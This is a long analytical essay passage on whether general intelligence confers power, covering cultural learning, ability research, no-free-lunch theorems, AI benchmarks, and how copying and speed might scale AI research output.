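If power depends on accumulated knowledge, it should also depend on how many people preserve and improve that knowledge. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Everyone first saw how to make both and could then learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved on it more often and were more likely to retain both skills. The players' brains were no different across group sizes.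 A short game with two products is much simpler than real history, but the experiment shows that group size alone can affect how well people preserve and improve knowledge.

Tasmania is the best-known real case, though it is disputed. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago. Bone tools and fish bones later disappear from its archaeological record. By the time Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to keep its more difficult skills.

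His model assumes that every learner tries to copy the most skilled of N people. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better than the original. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The skill improves if Δz is positive and decays if it is negative. In a larger population, somebody is more likely to surpass the best previous practitioner and give the next generation a better model to copy. Suppose α is seven times β for an easy skill. The skill then survives in any population above about 620. For a harder skill, where α is nine times β, the population has to exceed about 4,500. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show how an island with 4,000 people could keep the easy skill and lose the hard one without anyone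 becoming less intelligent.

Critics doubt that this is what happened. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on environment and way of life rather than population size, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited their needs. The Tasmanians may have given up fish because other food was better. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider archaeological evidence doesn't support the link with population either, though Henrich and others disputed their reading of it. So Tasmania by itself is weak evidence that people with equal brains can have very unequal powers. The explorers and the experiment are better evidence.

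### Differences among people

The opposite comparison is between people who share a culture but differ in ability. If thinking brings power, people who think better should be more successful, and to some extent they are. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites a 1997 review by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson for the claim that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of education, income and occupational status.

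Even one of the strongest predictors can be weak. In Tarmo Strenze's 2007 survey of long-term studies, intelligence test scores had a correlation above 0.5 with later education but only about 0.2 with income, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in income. Luck, health, family and choice of career must explain much of the rest.

Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) also found a plateau when they compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the army's ability tests for conscripts. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. This shows that the very highest earners owe their position mostly to something other than extra ability, but not that extra ability stops being useful.

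Inventions and discoveries are more relevant to premise 1 than salaries are, and they don't seem to show the same plateau. The American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed people who scored in the top 1% on a university entrance test at about age 13. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents and published more research than the bottom quarter. The comparison can't prove that ability was the cause, because the higher scorers may also have been more interested in science or had more encouragement.

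All of these studies cover a narrow range, because everyone in them has the same basic kind of brain and has lived in a society full of other people's knowledge. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a human and a mouse. Davis calls this "true and important", though he rejects some of the conclusions Bostrom draws from it. A trend measured over such a small range could rise steeply or flatten out beyond it.

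Test scores would not help much in describing such a mind. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom imagines learning that an AI has an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do, because it might only be extremely good at IQ tests.

Income also depends on how people rank against each other, which makes it a poor measure of power over the world. A cleverer applicant may get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, with no gain to society as a whole. Comparisons between countries avoid this problem, and Klotz cites studies linking economic development to investment in education and research. But rich countries can also afford more schools, and schools pass on culture as well as developing pupils' ability to think.

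### Does intelligence help a species survive?

Klotz accepts that general intelligence gives humans extraordinary power. He calls it a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities, which is close to calling it the master trick. But he doubts it is a good strategy for a species over evolutionary time. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs, which have very little brain, have lasted about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria, which have none, have lasted roughly three billion years.

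Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured intelligence either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. Small bodies, flexible diets and burrowing or aquatic habits helped animals survive, and the studies Klotz reviews don't list intelligence among the advantages. Among living animals, birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but mammals with large brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

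Klotz's most original claim, which he calls the *existential risk paradox*, is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger comes from intelligence itself, because people who can change their environment profoundly can't predict all the results.

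Klotz's comparison of lifespans is unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is only one. Humans also belong to older groups, such as the mammals, that survived the asteroid impact too. The comparison also selects lineages that lasted, and countless species without general intelligence have died out. No species with human-like intelligence existed during any of the great extinctions, so we can't tell from them how one would have fared. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently advanced species might have prevented an asteroid strike, but calls this speculative.

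Even if Klotz is right about survival, premise 1 is unaffected. Horseshoe crabs have lasted a very long time without deliberately changing the world, so they have persistence rather than power. Cyanobacteria did change it, by adding oxygen to the atmosphere, but not on purpose. A species can destroy itself with nuclear weapons only if it is powerful enough to build them. Klotz is warning about what power leads to, so he assumes that humans have it.

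### Could a machine inherit human culture?

The cultural explanation challenges the master trick argument more directly. If humans owe their power to thousands of years of shared learning, a brilliant machine on its own might be as helpless as an explorer in the Arctic without local knowledge.

The usual reply is that the machine could learn what people already know by reading what they have written. Leahy asks his listeners to imagine an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann that has read every book ever written. No human can read more than a tiny fraction of them. Such a machine would start with more of human culture than any person has ever had, and could connect ideas from fields whose specialists never meet.

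Yudkowsky uses the game of Go to argue that a machine might not need the knowledge humans have accumulated. Human players learn from teachers and from a huge store of past games, and the developers of the Go program AlphaGo gave it such a store to start from. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned in three days to play far better than any human, using only games against itself. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asks why other kinds of knowledge should be different, since humanity must have taught itself too.

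But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games inside a computer and always find out who won. People learned to make warm clothes and smelt iron by trying things on real skins and ore, and a machine can't replace those trials just by playing against itself. Go shows that a machine can do without human culture in some fields, but most fields that matter for bombs and rockets are much less like a game.

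Text also leaves things out. Local people learned much of what the explorers needed to know, such as how to sew a warm coat, by watching and practising. Yudkowsky believes the same of science. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he said that real scientific skill passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and that universities can produce many papers without it. If so, a machine that has read every paper may still lack the skill that produced the best of them. It could learn some of this skill from videos or from working with scientists.

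Inheriting a culture is also different from adding to it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a language model might one day debate an economics professor competently by rephrasing arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. They were discussing GPT-3, which later models have far surpassed, but the distinction still matters because human power came from people who learned what was known and then improved it. An artificial mind has to be able to do both to repeat that achievement.

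Ngo once found it fairly convincing that AI would leap ahead because humans had. After looking into the details, he decided that the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI systems won't go through. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from, and Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if they had. AI systems arrive in a world where humans already have a culture and can do what the machines can't yet, so he expects their impact to grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that AI will probably have its own, even if they aren't the ones humans crossed. For example, AI systems, unlike human brains, might gain ability by running on more hardware.

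Neither of them could settle this from human history, which contains only one such leap. But their exchange does show that a machine without a childhood or a tribe need not be powerless, because by learning from human writing it avoids the explorer's fate in any field that people have written about well. Learning from text doesn't give the machine an advantage over civilisation as a whole, because people have the same books.

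## Can one mind do every kind of task?

Premise 2 is that an artificial general-purpose mind could do what human minds have done. Some critics doubt that a system could learn many unrelated skills by a single method. Others accept that it could, but doubt that one system could hold all those skills at once. Still others think the system would be mediocre at everything, so a machine built for one job would always do that job better.

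The premise requires a learning method that works on many kinds of problems and a system with enough capacity to store what it learns. The system only has to match a capable human, who is worse than a pocket calculator at long division, so it doesn't have to beat every specialist. Several well-known objections address a much stronger claim.

### Does mathematics rule out a general learner?

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the physicist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to show that no learning method is better than any other. Suppose a forecaster has a record of wet and dry days and has to predict the next three. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely whatever happened before, every forecast gets one and a half days right on average, and studying the record doesn't help.

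Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the one with the most errors would work just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

Chollet cited a no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in a blog post, *Quickies*, that the theorem is trivial. Under the theorem, nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems, and Aaronson thought this a poor basis for conclusions about the limits of AI.

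Real problems are far from random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures randomness by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin flips usually need a program about as long as the list of results. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data sets can be shortened by much more than that, so they contain patterns that a learner can find.

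Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different fields share the same kind of pattern. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the numbers into "images" and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned enough from them for the researchers to prove that the networks had found real regularities. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained models favored the simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner biased toward simple explanations can do well in many fields.

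Wolpert objects that showing the real world isn't random doesn't tell anyone which method suits it, and that arguments for preferring simple explanations have to assume something about the world. He is right, but people who build learning systems can make the assumption and see whether it works. The evidence for a general learning method comes from such trials, and no theorem guarantees that they will keep succeeding.

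*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows, without relying on averages, that every learner fails at some task that another learner can master. One reason is that for any program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, we can write a second program that runs the first and always prints the opposite digit. The first program will be wrong every time, while a learner that happens to use the second program for its predictions will always be right.

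So no mind can learn everything. This limit also applies to any person who follows a definite procedure, yet people still built rockets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that if the no-free-lunch theorems showed general learning to be futile, they would contradict everyday experience. Premise 2 requires a machine that can learn what people have learned, and none of these theorems is evidence against that.

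### Does breadth cost depth?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) relies on the engineering maxim that nobody can make one product the best at everything. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss-army knife, which does many jobs passably and none of them very well. He says that after two hundred years of industrial machinery, machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. He also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale with humans near the top, since a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

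Hoel took Kelly's side in 2017, years before he called atom bombs an inconsequential effect of intelligence. He imagined an animal better adapted than every other species to every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution couldn't produce such an animal, because adapting to one environment makes a species less suited to another. Hoel thought the same was true of minds. He thought no brain could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and also plan world domination, and that a generalist that came close would lose at each task to a specialist that had given up the others.

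*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both writers, points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. A strict trade-off between abilities would produce the opposite pattern. Savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with much else, are rare.

Ordinary people's test scores can't show whether a much better mind would have to choose between kinds of task, because trade-offs become severe only near the limit of ability. The fastest runners at a school are often good at the long jump too, but Olympic sprinters and marathon runners are different people. Both are close to the limit of what a body can do, and the best build for one race is wrong for the other.

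The reply's better argument is that human brains have limits that computers don't share, though computers have limits of their own. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and has to get rid of heat, and signals travel slowly along nerves. Evolution also shaped our thinking for reproduction and for getting on with a small group of people, not for tasks like designing rockets. A machine might also be able to change its way of thinking to suit the task, so a trade-off that is permanent for a person might last only a few minutes for a machine.

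*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialists on the grounds that resources are limited. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it all on a few tasks or spread it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy available for each one approaches zero.

That conclusion is too strong for tasks that share skills. Suppose each of ten jobs takes 100 units of capacity, of which 80 go on skills that all the jobs use, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten specialists then need 1,000 units in total. A generalist needs the shared skills only once, so it needs 80 units for them and 20 for each job, or 280 in all. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how handling more tasks can take little extra capacity when the tasks overlap. Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real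 tasks overlap a good deal.

A specialist could spend all 280 units on one job and perhaps do it better than the generalist. Kelly and Hoel are probably right to expect specialists to keep an advantage wherever more capacity still helps. But a general-purpose mind can also use specialised tools. Computers are better than engineers at arithmetic, but they haven't replaced engineers, since part of an engineer's skill is knowing what to calculate. An artificial engineer could use the same software.

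### Are humans general-purpose minds?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, goes further than the trade-off objection and denies that humans are generalists even in a limited sense. In a podcast interview reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which computers play far better than people do because a human brain can't hold enough of the possible sequences of moves in memory.

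Chollet partly agrees. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. In a 2019 passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on the social network X in December 2025. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible problem. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thinks brains are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure given enough time and memory. He said a brain's design could, in that sense, learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting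 and gathering had invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors reply that people don't have enough time or memory. Someone with a pencil and paper could in theory work through Stockfish's calculations by hand, but a single move might take many lifetimes. They add that a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. The number of functions that turn just twenty yes-or-no answers into one yes or no has more than 315,000 digits.

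Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists that nobody would ever want to learn, so being unable to learn them is no great handicap. Hassabis's Boeing 747 example is a better argument than his Turing machine one. Humans designed that aircraft and the hydrogen bomb with specialised brains, so an artificial mind with the same limits should be able to design them too, and Premise 2 requires nothing more general than that.

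Goldfeder and colleagues don't deny that such a machine is possible. They want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". That is more than premise 2 requires. They disagree with Hassabis about what to call the goal and how best to reach it, and they expect specialisation to help. But the master trick argument would apply to the system they propose.

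### Many services instead of one mind

A wide range of abilities might not require a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular manufacturing, describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems each do a particular kind of work, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some would develop new services, so the collection could acquire skills it lacked. Drexler thinks such a collection could eventually reach a superintelligent level at practically everything, even if no part of it were a general-purpose agent.

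AI could improve in the same way. Drexler describes AI services taking over more and more of the research and development that people now do, which makes AI technology better, whereas the usual story has one system rewriting itself. He treats independent agents as one type of product the process might produce, and thinks it could run without them.

If Drexler is right, most of the argument for premise 2 still holds if we replace "mind" with "collection of services". The collection could do the work needed to develop bombs and rockets, but it might be too loosely connected to count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition.

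The difficulty is deciding who does what. When a rocket engine fails a test, somebody has to work out whether the cause is the fuel, the software or a badly made seal before calling in the right specialist. If people make those decisions, the services are excellent tools, but the range of tasks they can do depends partly on the people using them. If a service makes them, for any problem that might come up, that service is itself close to a general-purpose mind. Drexler could answer that managing a project is just another limited skill. That is plausible for routine projects, but less so for the first project of its kind, where nobody yet knows which specialists it will need.

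### Is general intelligence in machines impossible?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject premise 2 completely. They claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, however fast computers become. They argue that every program a computer runs has to implement a mathematical model, while human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in natural and social surroundings that keep changing. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what people do.

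Their formal argument uses the idea of *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has only $90. Over many rounds, almost everyone ends up with next to nothing, while a few enormous winners pull the average up.

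Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the ones a system trained on. Landgrebe and Smith say human behaviour and its surroundings never satisfy this condition, because both are non-ergodic. Even if a system does very well on its training data and on tests drawn from the same source, those results don't guarantee what it will do next.

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that brains are physical, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any finite physical system. They answer that this is an unproven conjecture. Even if it were true, somebody simulating a brain would have to know the initial state of its about 10²⁶ particles and of everything around it that affects it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so their case doesn't rest on a soul or anything else non-physical.

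Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle, but every other step of their argument has a gap. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself make a process impossible to describe mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, so their argument then depends on complexity. Also, a system that loses its guarantee of success isn't certain to fail. A doctor who trained on last year's patients has no guarantee of success with this year's, but usually copes.

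People cope with new situations too, as Landgrebe and Smith emphasise, and they consider this ability to be what intelligence is. But a human brain can also learn only from the past, through evolution or its owner's experience. So at least one kind of physical object can learn from the past and deal with what is new. Landgrebe and Smith would say that a brain does this without being a mathematical model. But an engineer can try to match the brain's results without copying how it gets them. Engineers built aircraft without a complete mathematical model of a bird, and Kelly notes that aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has.

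### What general AI systems can do

In 2017 the trade-off view fitted the evidence quite well. Hoel could point to one program that flew planes and another that filtered spam, and to research in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. Since then, general programs have been replacing the separate ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how image-recognition researchers once designed visual features by hand for each kind of task. Neural networks that learned their own features replaced these methods, and many fields have since moved to one design, the transformer, which can handle text, images and speech. Hoel later acknowledged that single systems had become good at many tasks, and he came to expect human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thought true superintelligence impossible.

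Measuring how general a system has become is harder. Each test, or *benchmark*, covers a limited set of skills and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Newer models then take harder tests that the older ones never took. To compare old and new models, Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is similar to one used to compare students who have taken different exams.

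The statistical model gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It also gives each benchmark a slope a, which measures how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. In its basic form, the score it predicts is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get 50%. If the slope, a, is 0.1, a system 10 points above the difficulty should get about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. If one system has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the same medium test and a hard one, the shared test makes it possible to put all three tests on the same scale.

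Epoch fixes that scale by assigning 130 points to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, lists a score of 167. This means GPT-6 Astra should score higher than GPT-5 on most of the tests, by an amount that depends on the test. It doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra is 11% more capable, because the scale has no natural zero.

One number summarises AI systems' results well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This does not by itself show that the systems have a single underlying ability, a g-factor of their own. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) warns that correlations like these can have several explanations. Cities with more dentists also have more bakeries, because both depend on population. Similarly, a company with a larger budget can train its model on more mathematics,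 computer code and medical texts. All the model's scores would then rise together even if the skills were unrelated inside the model.

The index also assumes that a test has the same difficulty for everyone. This works reasonably well when only AI systems take the tests, but not when people take them too, because some tests that nearly everyone finds easy are hard for AI. A model could therefore have a much higher combined score than most people and still fail at something a child can do.

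Premise 2 doesn't require a single underlying ability. A system with a thousand unrelated skills could design a rocket if they were the right skills. But the difference matters for predicting performance on untested tasks. Success on the 41 benchmarks would be a good sign for a new task if it came from one underlying ability, but if it came from many separate skills, performance on the new task would depend on whether the training happened to cover it.

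### From benchmarks to real work

High scores on a single benchmark can also mislead. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults, and leading models were scoring close to 80% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct answers. Some models could also reproduce the official solutions from memory, presumably because they had seen them in training. Leading models scored only about 23% on a new version whose problems were less likely to have appeared in training data. Those problems were also longer and harder, so memory explains only part of the drop.

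Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing. A test on work that no model could have seen before would help. Researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They chose two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference and gave the main question of each to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through long tasks by themselves. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results.

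The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. A run with a different company's model on one of the two papers had a similar result.

The successful half of this result counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't cope with material missing from their training data, since the agents had never seen these projects and still built everything the work needed. The other half counts against premise 2, because the minds behind the atomic bomb had to decide which questions to pursue as well as do the calculations. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders already knew their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The study also doesn't show how a capable human researcher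 from outside the project would have done in six days, which is the comparison needed to test the premise. GPT-6 Astra came out later, so the results may already understate what the best systems can do.

Physical work is another weak point. LeCun often cites *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. He says computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing a machine by sending it into an unfamiliar kitchen to make a cup of coffee.

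Whether this matters depends on what counts as a task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that leaving physical tasks out of a definition of AGI is a choice about which abilities are valuable, and they criticise a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues for making that choice without explaining it. Premise 2 covers only work that needs thought. That seems to include designing rockets and exclude making coffee, but it also includes some physical work. A machinist who feels a drill begin to bind and eases off is thinking, and a rocket factory needs many people like that. A mind without good robots would have to leave such work to humans.

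Leading researchers at Google DeepMind also see gaps in how AI systems think. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Hassabis said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, though The Decoder reported that year that he thought AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on the company's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Engineers on a rocket project learn something from every failed test and design the next engine differently. A system that couldn't do this would need people to keep learning for it.

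## What would copying and speed add to human-level ability?

One more human-level mind would add little to the roughly eight billion that already exist, so the human-level argument relies on copying and speed. Its strength depends on how much the world would gain from as many artificial minds as its computers could run.

Raising and training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, and a second one takes just as long. Once an AI system has been trained, copying it takes about as long as copying a very large file. The copies also don't sleep or take holidays. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that runs all year at human speed works more hours than four employees combined.

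Copies could also share what they learn. When one surgeon masters a difficult operation, every other surgeon still has to practise it, but when a developer trains an AI system to do something new, every later copy can do it too. Sharing is harder when separate copies learn different things. Copying files doesn't combine their lessons, so the copies have to write them down for each other, as people do, or the developer has to train a new system on all of them.

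In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of greater-than-human mind. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. Copying and faster computers could produce the speed and collective forms from minds no better than ours. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two.

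### How many copies could there be?

Building an AI system, which developers call training, takes far more computing than running the finished system. A developer who has just trained one therefore already has enough computers to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated the number in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training a human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

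10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

so the computing that went into training could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, that running it would take a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that its developer would have ten times the training compute she expected by then. If each copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies instead. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher total than his, though they also put the system's arrival later.

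Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicts that the computers used for training in about 2027 could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 50 times human speed would do as many hours of work as 50 million people working around the clock. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei compares such a system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. This is a forecast by someone whose company sells AI. He adds that the physical world might not respond fast enough for the copies to work at full speed.

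Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes the much smaller prediction that, over the next year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

### Why copies don't add up one for one

Suppose N equally able researchers work on a problem at the same time and their output grows as N^λ, meaning N to the power λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. This table shows output compared with that of a single researcher:

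| Copies | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

λ is likely to be below 1 because two researchers may make the same discovery, one may have to wait for another's result, and everyone has to spend time finding out what the others have done. Machines may lose less time to communication than human committees do, as Good expected.

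But copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many advisers each estimate a quantity and are typically off by 10 units. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 10,000 estimates is typically off by only 0.1. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically off by about 5, and adding more advisers can't bring it below that. A developer could reduce this problem by training some copies differently, but they would no longer be exact copies.

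Copies also have an advantage over people. A research institute that hires the best candidates first must accept weaker ones as it grows, but the ten-thousandth copy of an excellent researcher is as good as the first. It isn't clear which effect is larger. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the futurist Ramez Naam has argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

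Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. The economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues come closest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, a ratio of about 1.

In a standard model of research, that ratio equals λ/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A ratio of 1 fits λ = 1 and β = 1 just as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5. With 10,000 times as many researchers, progress would at first be 10,000 times faster if λ is 1, but only 100 times faster if λ is 0.5. So we can't tell from the estimate how much copying would help.

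The gain also depends on how many researchers a field already has. Suppose the world has ten million researchers and Karnofsky's 300 million copies join them. The world would have 31 times as many researchers, but even if laboratories and materials kept up, output would be only about 5.6 times as high if λ is 0.5, or 13 times as high if λ is 0.75.

A small field could gain far more. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggests that the top researchers behind the biggest advances in AI may number only in the "double digits". If there are 50 of them, adding 500,000 copies of equal ability would multiply their number by about 10,000.

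Faster thinking avoids the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, ten thousand copies at human speed have 100 times the output of one. If the hardware allowed it, the developer could use the same computing power to run 100 copies at 100 times human speed. The 100 copies would have ten times the output of one, and their speed would multiply that by 100, for a total of 1,000 times the output of one copy at human speed. Some research can't speed up this much, because the copies would have to wait for experiments.

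### Can minds make better minds?

A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe but can't design one. I. J. Good thought that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow, because improvements may get harder to find or some other input may run short.

To work out when the process would sustain itself, they start with *algorithmic efficiency*, A, which doubles whenever better software halves the computing needed to train a system to a given level of ability. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if A's percentage growth rate increases as A rises, even with a fixed number of people and computers.

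For example, suppose A is 100 and researchers add 10 a year, a growth rate of 10%. If they add 15 a year once A reaches 200, growth has slowed to 7.5%. If they add 20, it is steady at 10%. If they add 30, it has risen to 15%, and the better software is speeding up its own improvement.

In general, let E be the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when A rises by 1%. An acceleration is self-sustaining if E is greater than 1, and

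E = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of existing software on the search for better software, c is how much better software raises the abilities of AI systems, and b is how much those abilities speed up research. Economists have found that a is usually well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips, since easy improvements come first. AI is unusual because the product can do research on itself, which adds b × c.

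In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and physical resources are limited. He also notes that exponential growth in computing has often led only to linear gains in performance, as in chess.

The chess example depends on the scale used to measure ability. A 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so the odds of winning grow exponentially as the rating rises steadily. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because their condition depends on how much an extra point of ability speeds up research. Changing the size of a point changes b and c in opposite directions, so b × c stays the same.

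Thorstad's point about the slowest part is harder to answer. Suppose training a system involves two steps of 50 hours each and AI learns to do one of them 100 times faster. Training then takes 50.5 hours instead of 100, which is not quite twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the other step holds it back. Progress could accelerate again if AI also learned to speed up that step.

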